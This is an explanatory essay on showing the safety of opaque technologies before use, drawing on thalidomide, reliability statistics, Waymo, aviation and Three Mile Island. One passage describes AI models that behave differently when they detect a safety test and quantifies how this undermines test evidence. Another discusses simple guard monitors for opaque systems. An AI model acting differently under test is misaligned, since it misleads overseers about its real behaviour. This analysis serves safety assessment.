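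The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It seemed very safe because mice and rats survived enormous doses, and an overdose was usually far less dangerous than an overdose of the older sleeping pills. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, though nobody had established what it did to a fetus. If a woman took it during a few weeks early in pregnancy, her baby could be born with missing or shortened limbs or damaged organs. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died.

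In late 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently connected the injuries with the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide. She did not know how the drug worked, but she could see that the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults and then asked about pregnancy too.

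The tests correctly showed that the drug rarely poisoned the people who took it. Even tests on pregnant animals might have missed the birth defects, depending on the species, because researchers later found that thalidomide causes the limb defects in rabbits but that mice and rats largely resist them. Scherer could fairly answer that governments strengthened drug testing because of this disaster, so it does not count against the system he praises. But the newer tests cover birth defects because thalidomide caused them, and another drug may cause a kind of harm that nobody has thought to test for.

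Knowledge of the mechanism would probably not have come in time to help. Researchers did not identify cereblon, the main protein to which thalidomide binds, until 2010, nearly half a century after the drug's withdrawal. Doctors could protect patients without this knowledge once they knew who was at risk and when. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy, although the drug's mechanism was still unclear.

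### When ignorance was survivable

These disasters killed many passengers and patients but did not end steam travel or medicine. Several features of these technologies kept the harm to a level society could tolerate.

These technologies failed one unit at a time. When a boiler burst on the Ohio, it might wreck the boats moored alongside, but boilers on other rivers kept working. Even the worst accident, the explosion of the *Sultana* near Memphis in 1865, killed more than 1,000 people but did not threaten the country as a whole. Because failures were separate, people could also learn by comparing cases. Lenz could ask mothers of injured babies and mothers of healthy ones what they had taken, and Langlois and colleagues could calculate a rate from thousands of voyages. Engineers later designed boilers to limit the harm from each failure. As *Steam* explains, a water-tube boiler holds its water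 in many small portions, so a rupture is likely to stay local.

How quickly a failure shows itself matters too, and so does how fast the technology spreads in the meantime. A boiler explosion left no doubt that something had gone wrong. Thalidomide's harm took months to appear and longer for doctors to connect with the drug, while sales continued. If the number of people using a product doubles every *T* years and its harm takes *D* years to appear, then by the time the first users fall ill, the number of users has grown by a factor of

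2^(*D*/*T*)

If use doubles every year and the warning takes one year to come, twice as many people are exposed by then as at the start. If the warning takes ten years, 1,024 times as many are exposed. A one-year delay leads to the same increase if use doubles every 36 or 37 days. The safe speed of spread therefore depends on how long harm takes to show, and the longer it takes, the slower the spread has to be.

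People also need to be able to stop the harm once they discover it. Grünenthal took thalidomide off the West German market within about two weeks of Lenz's warning, and no further pregnancies were at risk once women stopped taking it. The damage from CFCs was much harder to stop because nobody could remove the molecules already in the air.

Some new technologies may lack these features. Leveson argues that engineers can no longer rely so much on learning from accidents and must put more effort into preventing the first one, because single accidents now do more damage and products reach the market sooner. She says the time from discovery to product fell from an average of 30 years in the early twentieth century to two or three years by 2004. Grace (2026), in *AI*, argues that AI also changes the scale of useful mental work. This work used to come almost entirely from human brains, so expanding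 it was slow and expensive, but AI lets people produce it industrially. A program can reach millions of users in a day, and if they all run the same model, they all get the same faults.

Systems that interact may also fail together. Scherer mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Many people blame the crash on interactions between automated trading programs. The designers could not predict how their programs would affect one another, even though, as far as Scherer knew, they understood their own. He regards such risks as easier to manage than those of a technology whose makers do not understand it, but the crash happened too fast for anyone to study one failure before the next.

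Experience is also weaker evidence about a system that adapts. A boiler corrodes, but it does not react to being inspected, so one that passes a pressure test on Monday will probably hold the same pressure on Tuesday. A program that keeps learning may behave differently a month after it is tested, and one that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave differently as soon as the test is over.

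The historical record cannot show how often such a system would cause a catastrophe, because it includes only technologies that civilisation survived. Also, not all opaque AI systems resemble the worst case. A program that sorts one hospital's X-rays, with a radiologist checking each result, has limited reach. Doctors can often catch its mistakes, and the hospital can switch it off. Even a very capable model is easy to withdraw if it runs only on its developer's computers, but if the developer has published the weights, other people can keep running their copies after the developer finds a fault.

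## How safety can be shown before use, with and without looking inside

If a technology's failures would be too harmful to learn from, people need evidence that it is safe before they rely on it. Testers can get some of this evidence from black-box testing, by running the system many times and counting its failures. But there is a limit to what this count can prove, and the limit is the same for transparent and opaque systems. Any further confidence has to come from another source, such as knowledge of the mechanism or experience with similar systems.

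### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the occasions when people call on it, and each occasion is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* occasions without failing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in 100, the system has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, so 100 successes are only weak evidence that *p* is lower. The chance of passing 300 in a row is only 5%, so a tester who sees 300 successes can conclude that *p* is probably below one in 100. Statisticians call this limit the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

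To find the bound for any number of trials, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is very close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

95% upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 successes in a row, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. For 99% confidence, those numbers rise to about 4,600 and 4.6 million.

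An electricity company used this method on the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) recount in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The company wanted to show that the system would fail on fewer than one in a thousand demands. Its simulator could produce emergencies in the same statistical mix as real ones. Showing this with 99% confidence requires 4,603 demands without a failure, and the company and the regulator settled on 5,000. A target of one in a thousand was enough because the reactor also had a simpler backup that used no software.

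If the system fails during the test, the engineers have to fix the fault and test again. Repeating the same test would be too lenient, because even a bad system will pass if it gets enough attempts. Littlewood and Wright calculated how long the next test should be. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system should handle another 5,635 demands without failing. If the first failure comes at the end of the original test, another 2,033 demands are enough. Both figures assume that the repair does not introduce a new fault.

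### Why a billion hours is out of reach

One failure in a thousand is far too many for some systems. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure of an airliner system about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many systems that could cause a disaster. Requirements like this call for ultra-high reliability, a failure rate too low for ordinary testing to confirm.

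Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no other information should expect from a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If the program fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). The observer does not know λ, so suppose that every value seems equally plausible at the start. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, high values of λ have become less plausible, in proportion to e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all values of λ, with these weights, gives

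chance of surviving *t* more hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of surviving another 10 hours but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of surviving a billion hours is about one in a million. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

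An observer who already has some confidence in the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence in that conclusion must come before the test. In one example, the observer wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer must have almost all of that confidence before the test begins.

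Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. The two NASA researchers calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

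| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

Fixing each fault as testing reveals it tends to improve a program less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often are usually found first. Each later fault also takes longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. They also cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A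 program can contain many such latent faults, present from the start but not yet visible, and still pass any practical test.

Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate far more hours of use. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this had raised the limits of what testing can show. After a very long simulated test, they added, the main doubt is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers can recognise a wrong one. They also rejected a view that other writers had attributed to them, that testing stops working at a fixed number such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do.

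### What Waymo's miles can show

Driverless taxis show what extensive testing can establish. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, or 0.67 per million miles. Over the same distance on similar streets, human drivers would have had about 1,020, or 3.77 per million miles. The human figure comes from police records, adjusted upward because about a third of injury crashes go unreported.

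With 182 events, chance has little effect on the estimate. The 95% range for Waymo's true rate is about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, far below the human figure. No plausible error in the adjustment for unreported crashes would close the gap, because even without the adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6.

Deaths are much rarer. In recent years between 1.1 and 1.3 people have died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so an average fleet would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on their rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, which would only just show that they were no more deadly than average.

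Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries in its main figures. It reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies that its cars were in about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. At most, then, about three of Waymo's crashes were fatal. The table shows the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes for each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
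|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The number of deaths cannot yet show that Waymo's cars are safer than average. The cars would need to drive about 2.5 billion miles without a death to show that their death rate was a tenth of the national one. That is roughly nine times as far as they had driven by June 2026.

The national death rate is also an imperfect standard. It includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It counts each death once even when several vehicles are involved, so it understates how many fatal crashes the average car is in per mile. And a car can be in a fatal crash without causing it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died that August after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. When the newsletter Understanding AI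 reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, the one that was most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of the driving software.

There is a good argument that Waymo's cars reduce deaths, but death counts alone don't establish it. Three serious crashes instead of 58 is too large a difference for chance to explain. If about the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo's cars as for human drivers, deaths must have fallen too. This is plausible, because the speed of a collision affects the risk of both serious injury and death. But it assumes that the software has no rare fault of a different kind, such as one that makes a car fail to brake at full speed in some unusual scene. Such a fault could add deaths while hardly changing the number of injuries.

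All these miles were also driven on public roads, so the evidence was gathered during use, not before it. Waymo treats the crash data as a check after the fact. It says it judges whether its cars are ready with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Learning from use is tolerable here because cars, like steamboat boilers, mostly fail one at a time.

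### When use differs from the test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. A program's failure rate depends on its setting. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar reservation about Waymo, because its cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The 271 million miles are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on an unmapped mountain road in snow.

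The trials must also vary as real use does. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, running it 4,603 times on one emergency provides no more evidence than running it once. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains that a software fault always causes a failure when the right circumstances arise, so the chance of failure depends only on how often they arise. The tests therefore have to include rare circumstances as often as they occur in real use, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows which circumstances are dangerous.

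Finally, the system must not behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen designed software for its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran. AI models can behave differently in tests without anyone having planned it, and some models in 2026 output statements during safety tests that they are probably being tested. Suppose a system detects nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only about 460 of its 4,603 successes would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the 99% upper bound on its failure rate there would rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. If nobody knows what share of the tests it detects, the successes set no upper bound on that rate.

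More tests of the same kind cannot solve this problem, because the system might recognise those too. Testers can try to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, or they can look inside the system for the part that tells tests apart from real use. In a program written by hand, that part would be a line of code that someone could find.

### What knowledge of the inside adds

An engineer who can calculate when a beam will buckle can also make it stronger than it needs to be. This margin works because loads vary smoothly, so a boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure will also hold its working pressure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this property because it usually fails on a particular combination of events rather than from too much of anything. A payroll program that can handle twice the usual number of employees may still fail on 29 February.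 Reading the code helps a programmer find such faults, but the programmer cannot add a margin to protect against the ones that remain.

A good record for the method of construction is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company has built *n* systems by the same method and all of them met their safety target. If the company knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next system also succeeds is

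(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, the formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next system meets its target, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it doesn't. The formula also assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

Simplicity helps more, because a simple design has fewer interactions between its parts and engineers have a better chance of checking them all. But every task requires a minimum level of complexity, and designers often use the flexibility of software to add functions that a simpler device would not have had. Moving these functions into electronic hardware does not solve the problem, because an equally complicated circuit can have equally subtle design faults.

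#### Redundancy

Aircraft designers protect against parts wearing out or breaking by installing duplicates. If two parts fail independently, each with a one in 10,000 chance, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Engineers can measure the chance of a single failure by testing, then calculate the chance of a double failure.

Copies of a program contain the same faults, so some engineers proposed having separate teams write different versions and letting the versions vote on each answer. Three voting versions give a wrong result only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version is wrong on a fraction *p* of runs, independently of the others, this happens on about 3*p*² of runs. Butler and Finelli give an example in which *p* is one in a million and the program runs once a second. The chance of failure is then about one in 100 million per hour. But if the versions do not fail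 independently, the chance per hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence. They had 27 versions of a program written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

They did so partly because some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose that one input in a thousand is difficult, that each version has a 70% chance of failing on a difficult input, and that the versions never fail on anything else. Each version then fails on 0.07% of inputs, as in the experiment. If the failures were independent, any two versions would fail together on about one input in 2 million. Instead, they would fail together on about one in 2,000, a thousand times as often.

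Testers cannot easily measure this dependence when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would be about a thousand times as common as if the versions failed independently, but a 100-year test would probably not reveal one. Redundant programs tend to be more reliable than single ones, but multiplying their failure rates does not prove ultra-high reliability.

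#### Formal proof

In formal verification, engineers write mathematical descriptions of what a program does and what it should do, then use other software to prove that the first satisfies the second for every possible input. Unlike testing, a proof covers a fault that would appear once in 5,000 years as well as one that would appear every day.

Rushby lists ways a proof can still mislead. Engineers may have misunderstood what the system needs to do, which he regards as the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Or they may have written it down wrongly, so that the proof is valid but does not mean what they think. The proof may also leave something out, such as the translation of the program into machine instructions. Finally, the software that checks the proof may have a fault, though he considers this the least serious concern. He knew of no false result from a major verification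 system that had then been used elsewhere.

He ranks these dangers from personal experience because there is little data. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, even though engineers had better tools for proof and more practice with them.

The need to write down correct behaviour is a particular obstacle for systems that learn from data. An engineer can state mathematically that a reactor must shut down above a certain temperature, but nobody can define as exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. This is largely why developers train networks to recognise pedestrians.

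#### A simple guard for a complicated system

Proof and redundancy can do more together than either does alone. Rushby describes pairing a complicated program that does the work with a much simpler one that monitors for danger and intervenes. The simpler program may be small enough for engineers to prove it correct. No proof is beyond doubt, so they assign a probability that the program is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that could ever make it fail.

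Engineers can multiply this probability by the complicated program's failure rate because whether the simple program contains a fault does not depend on which input arrives. They could not multiply the two programs' failure rates, because the same difficult input can make both fail. If the complicated program fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most about one in 100 million. Testing can establish the complicated program's failure rate, but the simple program's chance of being imperfect is a judgement, which Rushby thinks careful work could justify.

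The complicated program could be opaque, because this reasoning does not require anyone to understand it. Engineers do need to understand the guard, which must have a simple and reliable way to recognise danger and a safe action to take. In a reactor, a few instruments show when it is overheating, and the safe response is to shut it down. A program that gives medical advice has no such safe action, and it has no simple test for danger either, since recognising bad advice may take as much skill as giving good advice.

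### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Margins, redundancy and proof all depend on what engineers believe about the system and its surroundings, and even well-supported beliefs can be false. The sociologist Downer (2010) illustrates this in *Anatomy of a Disaster* with an accident involving one of the most closely studied kinds of machine.

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its cabin tore away, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The rush of air carried a flight attendant out of the plane to her death. The pilots landed the plane, and everyone else survived.

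The aircraft's skin was made of aluminium sheets held together by glue and rivets. The glue had bonded badly when the plane was built, and over the years salt water seeped between the sheets. The resulting corrosion forced them apart and put extra stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes.

Boeing's engineers knew that such cracks occurred and had two reasons not to worry much about them. They believed that a crack would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it. They had also divided the skin into ten-inch panels bordered by metal strips called tear straps, which were meant to turn a spreading crack aside so that the skin would open in a small flap and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. But on Flight 243 a row of tiny cracks between neighbouring rivets suddenly joined into a crack longer than 40 inches, and the straps did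 not stop it.

Boeing had tested both beliefs. To check the tear straps, its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, because they expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. The skin flapped open as planned. To check for metal fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, equivalent to twice the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks. But that fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry building, while the Aloha plane was 19 years old, badly glued and had spent its working life in sea air. The engineers had left out these conditions, which turned out to matter, because they believed fatigue depended on the number of flights.

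Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a technical belief that engineers had good reasons to hold but that turns out to be wrong. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small faults combine by chance. The same combination is unlikely to happen twice, but a false belief affects every machine that engineers built on it. In 1954 metal fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners within four months. Investigators could not learn the cause from the first crash because the wreckage was under the sea. After the second, they found that stress was building up at the corners of the square windows.

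American investigators put much of the blame for the Aloha accident on the airline's maintenance, which suggests that the accident was avoidable. The airline replied that it had followed the rules. Downer thinks the warning signs were clear only in hindsight, because an inspector who saw tiny cracks had no reason to think they could join up. Stricter inspections might still have saved this plane without anyone understanding the danger, much as thicker iron protected steamboats from causes of explosion that nobody had identified. But the airline would have needed a reason to be stricter than the engineers thought necessary.

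The failure of the 737's skin surprised engineers even though they could see every part of it and had a detailed theory of how it behaved. Being able to see the mechanism did help afterwards, because investigators could examine the torn metal, work out how the cracks had joined and tell other airlines what to look for.

### Why jetliners are reliable and reactors are harder to judge

Regulators require a critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion hours between failures. Testing cannot confirm this figure, and redundancy calculations rest on doubtful assumptions. Certification rules for aircraft software do not solve the problem. Rushby notes that the guidelines in force when he wrote set 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The difference between the two categories implies that the second should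 be a hundred times as reliable, and it is not clear how one more objective could achieve that.

Yet airliners have been about as reliable as the regulators predicted. By one calculation from the 1990s, a traveller who took a random flight every day would have to fly for 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) tries to explain how predictions that should not work have been right.

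His answer is that regulators in practice rely on the record of earlier airliners, not on the tests and calculations. Each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown for millions of hours, so regulators look at how those performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will not make the new one less safe, and expect a similar record. Manufacturers help by changing little at a time. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised large fuel savings, but airliner makers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. When something goes wrong, the industry spends heavily to find the cause and corrects the design. The correction stays useful because the next aircraft is much like the last.

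On this account, airliners became safe through a long series of failures that society could survive, as steamboats did. Engineers still need to understand the mechanism to trace a failure to its cause and to judge whether a change is really small. They sometimes misjudge this. Littlewood and Strigini warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that was not built for it. In some large programs, a repair eventually becomes as likely to make the software worse as to improve it.

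Concorde's record suggests that breaking with past designs can make an airliner less safe. The supersonic aircraft needed a new wing shape, new alloys and a nose that tilted down so that the pilots could see the runway. Many people remember it as safe, and it had only one fatal crash in 27 years of service, near Paris in 2000. But only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. The figure of 19,000 years implies a risk of about one in 10 million per flight. At that rate, the chance of a fatal crash in Concorde's whole career would have been about one in 200. One crash is too few to measure the aircraft's risk, but it is fair evidence that Concorde was less safe than ordinary airliners, as Downer concludes.

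Nuclear reactors have neither the long record nor the stable design of airliners. About 400 were operating in 2011. If all of them had run continuously for 60 years without an accident, they would have accumulated about 210 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, this would show only that accidents happen less than once in 70 million hours, far short of a billion. Reactors also vary much more than airliners, because they work on several different principles. Builders adapt even plants of the same type to local conditions such as the risk of floods or earthquakes, so a lesson from one plant may not apply to another.

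The same small record is enough to show that some claims of extreme safety are too optimistic, although confirming such a claim would take an enormous number of hours without an accident. Downer cites estimates that there has historically been one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one every three to nine years.

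Nuclear experts often reply that the reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima differed from the ones they are defending. That may be true, and a better design may well be safer. But Downer points out that anyone who rules out accidents at other kinds of plant as evidence about a reactor must also rule out those plants' years without accidents.

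## Whether people can control a system they do not understand

Even a system that passed every test will sometimes go wrong in use, and its operators then have to keep the fault from causing an accident. Many people assume that operators must understand the system to do this. A well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to prove this assumption.

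### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to settle whether someone who controls a complex system can do without a model of it. In their set-up, a regulator is whatever does the controlling, such as an airport's control tower. The rest of the system is in some state *s*, the regulator takes an action *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

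*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is how often each outcome occurs. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other could make the entropy lower.

The proof is short. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could take the action with the commoner outcome slightly more often and the other slightly less often. The outcomes would then vary less, so the regulator was not optimal after all. Any actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore have the same outcome. All but one of them are superfluous, and the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one action for each state:

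*r* = *h*(*s*)

This function from states to actions is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

The proof is sound, but it supports a much weaker claim than the title makes. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in the real world. The measure of success is also odd, since a heating system that always let a house freeze to the same temperature would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. A function from states to actions is also a very minimal kind of model. The rule "heat the room if it is cold, and otherwise don't" qualifies, though it contains nothing about why rooms get cold.

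Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They count a regulator as good if it and its surroundings never leave some set of acceptable conditions once they are in it. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as new readings arrive. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can credit it with only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial, and reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must start by building a model.

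### What feedback can do

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. When the room warms, the strip bends back and turns the heating off. This works even if nobody in the house knows how thick the walls are or which windows are open. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that a thermostat does contain a model of room temperature in the theorem's sense. If so, the theorem holds for the thermostat, but only because a bent metal strip counts as a model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that people must understand a system to control it.

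The thermostat uses feedback, which means measuring a result and correcting the error. Suppose that the temperature is wrong by an amount *e*, and that at each step a controller corrects a fraction *k* of the error. Then

next error = (1 − *k*) × *e*

If *k* is 0.5, the error halves at each step. Any value of *k* between 0 and 2 eventually removes the error, so the designer needs only a rough idea of how powerful the heater is. The direction of the correction matters more, because a controller that cools a room when it is too cold multiplies the error by 1 + *k* at each step.

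Delay can also defeat feedback. If the controller's reading is always one step old, then

next error = current error − *k* × previous error

When *k* is 1, prompt feedback would remove the error in a single step. With the delay, an error of one degree goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats indefinitely. If *k* is greater than 1, the swings get larger. People cause similar swings in an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap before the water has had time to change. Someone controlling a system therefore needs to know which direction their actions move it, roughly how strongly, and how long they take to work. This is much less than a full explanation of the mechanism, and people can often learn it by trial and error.

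Conant and Ashby regarded feedback as an inferior method because it always leaves some variation. In their example, a cow's brain triggers the production of more heat once its blood has cooled. But if icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body starts producing heat before the blood cools, so its brain temperature rises without falling first. Responding to causes in this way can in principle prevent errors altogether, but it requires knowing what those causes will do.

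People can use feedback to control a system they do not understand if they can measure the harm, it develops slowly enough for them to respond, and they can reverse it. Doctors can adjust a patient's dose of metformin by measuring blood sugar, although nobody fully understands how the drug works. Thalidomide did not meet the first and last conditions, because nobody was measuring its effect on the fetus and the injuries were permanent. Feedback also cannot protect people from a catastrophe that begins with the first error.

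### Observability

Feedback also fails if the controller measures the wrong thing. Control theorists call a system observable if its outputs over a limited time, together with any known inputs, are enough to work out its complete state. The state of a car travelling along a straight road at a constant speed consists of its position and speed. Someone who sees the car at 100 metres and then, a second later, at 120 metres can work out that it is doing 20 metres per second. But they couldn't work out its position from the speedometer alone, because the reading would be the same anywhere on the road.

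There is a general test for systems that follow linear rules. Write the state as a list of *n* numbers, *x*. At each step *x* changes to *Ax*, and the instruments show *Cx*, where *A* and *C* are tables of numbers called matrices. The readings are then *Cx*, *CAx*, *CA*²*x* and so on. The system is observable if the rows of

*C*, *CA*, *CA*², …, *CA*^(*n*−1)

include *n* independent ones, which gives as many independent equations as there are unknowns. For the car, position readings give the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. Speed readings give (0, 1) twice, so the second reading adds nothing.

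The calculation uses *A*, the rule by which the system changes, so a person can work out a hidden state from instrument readings only if they have roughly the right idea of how the system behaves. Observability differs from transparency because a person may know exactly how a machine works and still lack the readings to tell what it is doing at the moment.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel continued to give off heat. Pressure rose in the cooling system and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators had many instrument readings, but several were misleading.

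| What the operators saw | What was happening |
|---|---|
| A light indicated that the relief valve had closed. | The light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close the valve, which was still open. |
| The water level was high in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. | Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank, while the system as a whole was losing water. |
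| Backup pumps for the steam generators were running. | Closed valves blocked their water for about eight minutes. |

The operators had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, when the reactor needed more. No instrument measured the water level around the fuel, but the pressure was falling while the level in the pressuriser rose, which was a sign that water was boiling in the reactor. The operators knew of this condition in general terms but had no specific training in its dangers. More than a hundred alarms also went off in the first few minutes. About half of the core melted, though the building around it contained most of the radioactive material.

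Perrow built his theory of normal accidents on this case in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that meet two conditions. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot immediately see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and operators cannot pause the process to think. A university meets only the first condition, since its departments can usually wait for one another, and a dam meets only the second, since its parts interact in fairly simple ways. Perrow thought that a nuclear plant met both.

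Perrow also thought the two conditions called for incompatible kinds of management. People close to an unexpected problem need the freedom to work out what is happening, but a fast-moving process requires them to follow a drill without hesitation. He believed better managers could not resolve this conflict, so he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

The accident at Three Mile Island was less surprising than this account suggests. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water at first. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Their own valve had stuck open a year before the accident, which is why it had an indicator light. People in the industry therefore already understood much of what went wrong,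 whereas Downer's epistemic accidents result from false beliefs. Perrow's theory explains well why the operators found the accident so hard to follow, but less well why nobody had prepared them for it.

### Organisations that run hazardous systems safely

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear plant, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. On a carrier, where planes may land about a minute apart, officers normally give orders through a strict hierarchy. But anyone on deck who sees a danger can stop a landing, whatever their rank, and the hierarchy then resumes. If this works, Perrow was wrong to think that an organisation could not combine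 drill with local judgement.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so their work cannot show how often other organisations fail despite doing the same things. Carrier crews also practise the same operations thousands of times, and most of their mistakes are easy to see. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, not knowing what it was, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them. A supporter of high-reliability theory could point to the officer, but Sagan found so many such incidents that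 he thought Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

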